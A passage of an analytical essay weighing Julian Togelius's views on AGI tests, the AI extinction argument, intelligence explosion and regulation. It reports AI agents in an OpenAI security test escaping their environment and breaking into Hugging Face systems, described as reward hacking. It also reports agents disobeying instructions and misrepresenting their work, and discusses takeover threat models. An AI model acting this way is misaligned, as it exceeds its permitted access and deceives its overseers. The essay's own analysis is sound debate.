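In February 2026, Ying, Truong and colleagues came fairly close to this test with *AI GAMESTORE*. They sampled 7,500 games from Steam and the App Store, kept 100 popular ones that suited short play, and had an LLM write simplified versions. People played these and asked for corrections. The researchers keep 90% of the games private so that AI developers cannot train on them.

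They then recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven AI models had the same amount of game time, but the game paused every second to give them time to respond. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score, and the models took 12 to 18 times as long as people. They did worst on games that require memory, planning or working out how the game behaves.

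The 8.5% is a geometric mean, which gives great weight to failures. Ying and colleagues set the human median at 100 and counted any score below 1 as 1. A model that equalled the median player on half the games and failed completely on the other half would score √(100 × 1), or 10. The models they tested did much worse than people, but unevenly, making almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and usually reaching 10–30% of the human level on the others.

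All seven models date from 2025, and progress since then has been very fast on another set of unfamiliar games, ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark of abstract, turn-based puzzle games comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that François Chollet co-founded. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

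Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the second setup Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles.

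The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the one the benchmark supports. The lower score is better for comparing companies, because every model plays under the same conditions. But the extra software contains nothing specific to any game. It lets the model carry its thinking forward, as human players do anyway, so it is not the kind of custom software that Togelius and colleagues complained about. In a further experiment, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own game-specific software. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols.

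Even the lower score contradicts "almost certain failure" on every unseen game. Astra is also not the only model that does well. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores above 97% in November for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Many smaller models still fail. Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 82% on an earlier ARC benchmark of static puzzles but under 3% on this one.

Like a new video game, these puzzles require players to explore, guess the aim and plan several steps ahead, but they lack many of a video game's other main difficulties. Nothing happens until the player moves, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The puzzles have no realistic 3D scenes or open-ended goals. They are also short. ARC Prize's human testers attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, while the test Togelius and colleagues propose involves tens of hours on one game.

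Some systems play commercial 3D games. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, from 2025, can act in some that it was not trained on, but Popular Science reports that Togelius and colleagues still consider such models well short of a human player. Their top-100 test therefore remains open, and good results on ten-minute puzzles do not show whether a system would pass it.

Failing the test might also matter less than they suggest. They argue that an AI system that cannot cope with a new video game is unlikely to cope with the real world. But Togelius himself now describes agents as superhuman, in some senses, at coding and mathematics, and he uses them for research, so an AI system can evidently do a lot of valuable work without being good at video games.

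### Claims that AGI has arrived

In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. ARC Prize, whose benchmark supplied some of the most striking evidence, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

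These statements are good evidence for Togelius's complaint that the term is lazy. Astra's benchmark results are more informative. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's figures of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of very hard mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a computer-use benchmark) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The percentages are not directly comparable, but they show that Astra is far from perfect at some kinds of office work.

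The same results count against his other claim, that current AI is not very general. One model can now prove theorems, operate a computer and learn unfamiliar puzzle games. He had good grounds for the claim in September 2024, and AI's difficulty with physical skills and long video games still supports it, but the claim is now much weaker.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more careful case in a commentary in Nature in early 2026, before Astra existed. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their main arguments. They agree that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary, but say that people can still recognise clear cases, such as humans, who have it, and pocket calculators, which do not. They argue that we judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and that today's LLMs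 qualify by the same standard.

This is a serious reply to Togelius because it does not need the exact definition he says is impossible. But clear cases offer little guidance on a system that resembles a human in some ways and a calculator in others. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out that the commentary first describes AGI as able to do almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do, but later dismisses the demand for a body as bias towards humans. If controlling a body is a cognitive task, dismissing that demand changes the definition. Tim Maudlin objects to relying on behaviour at all, since an enormous table of prepared answers could in principle give the same replies without any intelligence.

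Kenny Easwaran points to a passage in which Chen and his co-authors mention the view that general intelligence does not exist even in humans. They call this view coherent but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Togelius holds something close to it. The argument by Chen and his co-authors therefore shows at most that LLMs are general in the sense that people are, and Togelius could accept this while denying that either is general in any deeper sense.

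In his January 2025 essay, Togelius listed proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, among the things that might count as thinking. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859, and in November 2026 it was proved with AI. The proof removes a very hard item from the list of things AI cannot do, but it does not help settle the separate dispute over what AGI requires, such as whether it must also be able to tie shoelaces, which Togelius listed too. Togelius could add that mathematics, like programming, is a game with clear rules and reliable feedback, but mastering such games is no longer a narrow ability if they include research mathematics and most software.

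## Why does he reject the extinction argument, and what does he fear instead?

In Togelius's summary of the extinction argument, an AI system becomes smarter than any human, so it can make itself smarter still. It then takes over the world and perhaps kills everyone, because it does not care about people. In *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, Togelius (2023) wrote that he did not find this believable and that there is "no credible existential threat from AI". He added that predictions of AI doom are less concrete than the threats of nuclear war, pandemics or asteroids. He had made his main case that April in *Is Elden Ring an existential risk to humanity?*, named after a popular video game.

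### The comparison with a video game

Togelius begins with a deliberately silly argument that the video game Elden Ring threatens humanity. Millions of people have installed the game, which takes up about 50 gigabytes and is so complex that nobody fully understands it. It can read and write files on the player's hard drive and communicate over the internet. It is full of violence, and many of its characters would happily kill all humans. Nobody believes the game itself will do this, and Togelius asks why other software should be different.

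One objection to his comparison of AI with Elden Ring is that the game is not AI. Togelius replies that "AI" is just the name of a research field and its products. GPT-4 writes text, Stable Diffusion makes pictures and AlphaGo plays Go. In his view they have little in common except gradient descent, a method of adjusting a program's numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. Another objection is that people should worry about systems that have goals, modify themselves and spread over the internet. In 2023 he knew of no AI system that did this any more than Elden Ring did. Computer viruses had been spreading and modifying themselves since the 1980s, and few people feared that they would end the world.

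That leaves future systems that are "intelligent", and Togelius thinks the argument about them relies on two different meanings of that word, a mistake philosophers call equivocation. People call a system intelligent because of something they can observe, such as its good essays. They then assume that an intelligent system could deceive people, improve itself and seize power. Good essays are no evidence of those abilities, but using the same word for both makes this easy to miss.

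Togelius therefore proposes banning "intelligence" and its near-synonyms from the argument. Anyone who predicts extinction would then have to say which systems can improve themselves and by how much, which can trick people, which want anything at all, and why society would be so easy to destroy. He puts the burden of proof on the people making the prediction.

This is a good objection to inferring directly from test scores that an AI could take over the world. But there could still be evidence that an observed ability leads to a dangerous one. For example, skill at finding software flaws is easy to observe and clearly affects whether a system could escape a computer network.

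Togelius also gives a reason to doubt that greater intelligence would bring power. He imagines the smartest person you know thinking ten times faster, with ten times the long-term memory. He expects them to be a very good programmer but not to take over the world, and points out that the most powerful people are not those with the highest IQs. But software, unlike a person, can be copied. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if AI reached expert level at AI research without costing more to run. Large, well-coordinated groups have taken over countries, even though one brilliant person is unlikely to do so.

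### Intelligence as a quantity

In August 2023 Togelius questioned another assumption, that intelligence is a single quantity without an upper limit. Mass is such a quantity, and it has a simple definition that works for any object. Intelligence might be more like colour, which has several components, each with a maximum. It might also be like funniness. People roughly agree on which jokes are funnier, but if the funniest joke you know scores 10, it is hard to imagine one that scores 100. Togelius admitted that he was confused, and concluded only that the common view is "very questionable".

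If he is right, it is unclear what people mean when they say that an AI system will keep making itself more intelligent. But an intelligence explosion only requires AI to keep getting better at AI research, even if intelligence is not a quantity without limits. Chan and colleagues describe a process in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems.

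This process speeds up if r, their measure of the returns to research effort, is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that each time it becomes twice as productive, the next doubling takes 1.6 times as much work because the easy ideas are gone. Because the AI is twice as productive, that doubling takes only 0.8 times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates, and r is about 1.5. If the next doubling took 2.5 times as much work, it would take 1.25 times as long, so progress would slow down, and r would be about 0.8.

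Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. They stress that the data are limited, and they list possible obstacles: shortages of training data and of computing power for experiments, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that take months. An upper limit on ability would also stop the process, but it would be reassuring only if the limit were close to the human level, and Togelius gives no evidence that it is.

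### The argument without the word "intelligence"

With what is known in late 2026, the argument can be restated much as Togelius asked:

1. Companies sell AI agents that pursue a goal for an hour or more, writing and running code as they go.
2. Agents do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, which speeds it up.
3. The research keeps accelerating until people can no longer understand or check what the agents do.
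4. Some agents pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and people cannot shut them down.
5. Those agents obtain the means to kill everyone, and use them.

Togelius himself has supplied some of the evidence for the claim about agents. In *Where we're at*, Togelius (2026) wrote to a mailing list in May that he had asked Claude Code, an agent available for $20 a month, to come up with a research idea, run the experiments and write the paper. It did all this in about an hour without help.

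There is also fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The size of the effect is very uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and the estimate falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Outsiders also cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

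Several of Togelius's factual premises from 2023 no longer hold. AI systems now pursue goals and act over the internet in ways that the video game Elden Ring does not, and they help improve their successors. His remark that leading AI systems have little in common also matters less now that a single model can prove theorems, write software and learn unfamiliar puzzle games.

The later steps have much less support. Nobody knows whether the acceleration will continue long enough to leave people behind. Chan and colleagues report that current agents sometimes disobey instructions and misrepresent their work, but that is far from a lasting conflict with humanity. They suggest that more capable systems might form hard-to-contain networks outside their operators' computers, and that loss of control could, at the extreme, lead to extinction. Their main argument does not describe how such a network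 would kill everyone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. Togelius's question about why society would be so easy to destroy still needs an answer.

In his 2024 book, Togelius adds that "building agentic systems is a choice". This is true, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks dangerous agents are inevitable. But many companies have now made that choice, and any company that stopped on its own would lose customers to the others. Governments or a joint agreement could require them all to stop, but Togelius opposes legal limits on AI models.

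### The November 2026 article

Togelius returned to extinction in November 2026, in the article he wrote with Hattiangadi and four others. Togelius and his co-authors respond mainly to Chan and colleagues, a group that includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They object that Chan and colleagues do not rigorously specify how AI research must progress to cause an intelligence explosion. Research could hit bottlenecks in model design, hardware or data, or it could need breakthroughs in cognitive science.

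They overstate their opponents' position by writing that Chan and colleagues predict the full automation of AI research by 2028. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028, and say only that full automation in the next few years "should be taken seriously". They also discuss several of the bottlenecks at length. A better objection is that a conceptual breakthrough may be missing, because data on past progress cannot rule this out.

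Hattiangadi and colleagues estimate that the risk is tiny because there is no roadmap to AGI, which in their view makes any expectation of achieving it soon pure speculation. This does not follow, because something may be fairly likely even if people have no roadmap and cannot say when it will happen. Evolution produced human intelligence without any plan. Togelius wrote in 2023 that it is impossible to know which technical method will lead to the next advance, which is a reason for uncertainty in both directions.

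If, to use invented numbers, there were a 10% chance of AI far more capable than people within ten years, and a 5% chance that such AI would kill everyone, the risk would be 0.5%, or 1 in 200. Most people would not call that minuscule. For the risk to be tiny, at least one of the two numbers has to be tiny, and not knowing how to build such AI does not make either of them tiny. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine the odds, which is a problem both for people who announce a 20% risk and for people who announce a negligible one.

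In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) complains that he often cannot tell what people mean when they confidently dismiss AI risk. They may be sure that the risk is negligible, or they may think we should ignore it even if it is not. He finds both positions unreasonable. Hattiangadi and colleagues clearly take the first, so they need strong evidence that the risk is low, not just a lack of evidence that it is high.

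They also ask why machines should be able to build something more intelligent than people when people do not know how to do it. But people have already used AI to do things they did not know how to do, such as proving the Robbins conjecture. Human ignorance is therefore not a firm limit on what AI can help to achieve, though success in mathematics does not show that AI can design a better AI.

The article also weakens its reply by relying on "AGI", the term Togelius had advised against in 2025. Chan and colleagues make their case in terms of automated AI research, which may not require AGI in every sense of the word. An agent could be excellent at AI research and still unable to cook or play a new video game. The claim that "AI will soon carry out months-long AI research projects" is much harder to call baseless than the claim that "companies will soon achieve AGI". It might still be wrong,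 but it is based on measurements and trends.

Hattiangadi and colleagues have a stronger argument when they discuss that summer's best-known AI incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks went beyond their test environment and broke into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. Press reports said the agents had "gone rogue". Hattiangadi and colleagues call it reward hacking, which means performing a task in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that loses points whenever its front bumper touches something might learn to drive backwards. They hold OpenAI fully responsible because it trained the models to be very persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision.

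They are right that a program's behaviour does not excuse the company that runs it. But their explanation is less reassuring than they suggest, because an agent's intentions matter for assigning blame but have little effect on the damage it can do. A vacuum cleaner that finds a loophole drives backwards, while a capable security agent that finds one may break into another company. The incident also meets the standard Togelius set in 2023, since it involves a specific ability of existing software. It supports the claim that agents can escape their developers' control for a time, but not that they could kill everyone.

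### Regulation

Togelius's case against regulating AI models is separate from his view of extinction. In November 2023 he contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which governments can control because making them takes rare materials, special equipment and thousands of people. He argued that AI relies on fairly simple mathematics that any computer can do, and that if a law restricted one method or size of model, researchers would find another way to the same result. He concluded that effective limits would require an authority to monitor what people do on their own computers and phones, which he called "an absolute nightmare". He wanted to ban attempts to regulate large models and instead regulate products by their purpose, such as credit scoring or cancer diagnosis.

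Any computer can do the mathematics needed to train a leading model, but most would take far too long. A powerful gaming computer performs roughly 10^14 operations per second, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take it about 32,000 years. Even 10,000 such computers, perfectly coordinated, would need more than three years. For now, only organisations with large data centres can train leading models, so governments can regulate those organisations without inspecting personal computers. The European Union's rules on AI models themselves, enforced since August 2026, apply to the companies that provide the models. Chan and colleagues similarly propose that AI companies report on their automated research and admit outside auditors. They share some of Togelius's distrust of governments, and warn that a badly designed law could slow down every company except a favoured one.

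Togelius was right about size thresholds, though. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took less than 10^26 operations to train. A law that covered only models above that figure would miss them. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's strongest models may have exceeded that figure, and that the most dangerous abilities may still require a lot of computing.

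A limit could instead depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan notes that this measure doesn't cover the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. If training keeps getting cheaper, small groups may one day be able to train dangerous models, and Togelius's warning about surveillance will then be more relevant.

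The OpenAI incident exposed a gap in his alternative, regulating products. The agents were in an internal test, not on sale, so product rules might not have applied to them. Hattiangadi and colleagues blame OpenAI for how it ran the test. Togelius can consistently blame a company without wanting limits on its models, but a law to prevent such tests would have to cover what developers do before they have a product.

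### Science, human excellence and energy

Togelius takes some other harms from AI much more seriously. One is the automation of science, which he wrote about in December 2025. His experiment the following May, in which Claude Code wrote a paper, showed one way it could go wrong. He found the paper boring but saw no major errors, and thought it had a decent chance of acceptance at a conference in his field. Anyone could now produce a hundred such papers before the next deadline. He suggested that conferences stop accepting anonymous submissions, so that researchers would have to answer for everything they submit.

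Peter Mawhorter, another games researcher, replied with a list of 18 faults in the paper and its code, then revealed that he had made up many of them. His point was that all 18 were plausible and would take a lot of work to check. Some were real, including a reference to an article that does not exist and statistical results that were nearly impossible given the paper's own data. Togelius had missed these, so an expert's quick reading is not enough. Mawhorter argued that research requires a person who understands it, and that careful checking might cancel out any time the agent saved.

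Better agents would make fewer mistakes, but they would leave people even less room to excel, which is Togelius's other worry. Tómas Rúnarsson wrote in the same discussion that doctoral students should learn to direct AI, but that they develop judgement by struggling with ideas and making mistakes. If agents do all the work that beginners used to learn from, fewer people may become good enough to direct them.

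This fear is in some tension with Togelius's confident rejection of the extinction argument. AI research is also a science, and one of the easier ones to automate because most of it happens on computers. If automation could push people out of science, it could push them out of AI research, which is what worries Chan and colleagues. Togelius can still reply that people would lose meaningful work long before they were in any danger of extinction.

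The last harm is AI's use of energy. Hattiangadi and colleagues write that AI is expected to account for 3% of global energy consumption by 2030, and that fossil fuels will probably meet most of the extra demand. They fear that the race to build AGI could hasten catastrophic climate change. The environmental writer Bill McKibben (2026), in *Hold my (warm) beer*, quotes two people who think AI is getting too much attention in climate debates. Aniket Shah of the investment bank Jefferies says that growing demand from data centres is not among the top five causes of the problem, and the former US vice-president Al Gore says that many other activities produce far more emissions.

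Even if the 3% figure is right, the other 97% of energy use will matter much more to the climate. AI's share is still worth reducing, since emissions need to fall quickly and AI is adding to them. Hattiangadi and colleagues take the climate risk from AI seriously although its size is uncertain, yet they treat uncertainty about the path to AGI as a reason to put the risk of extinction close to zero.
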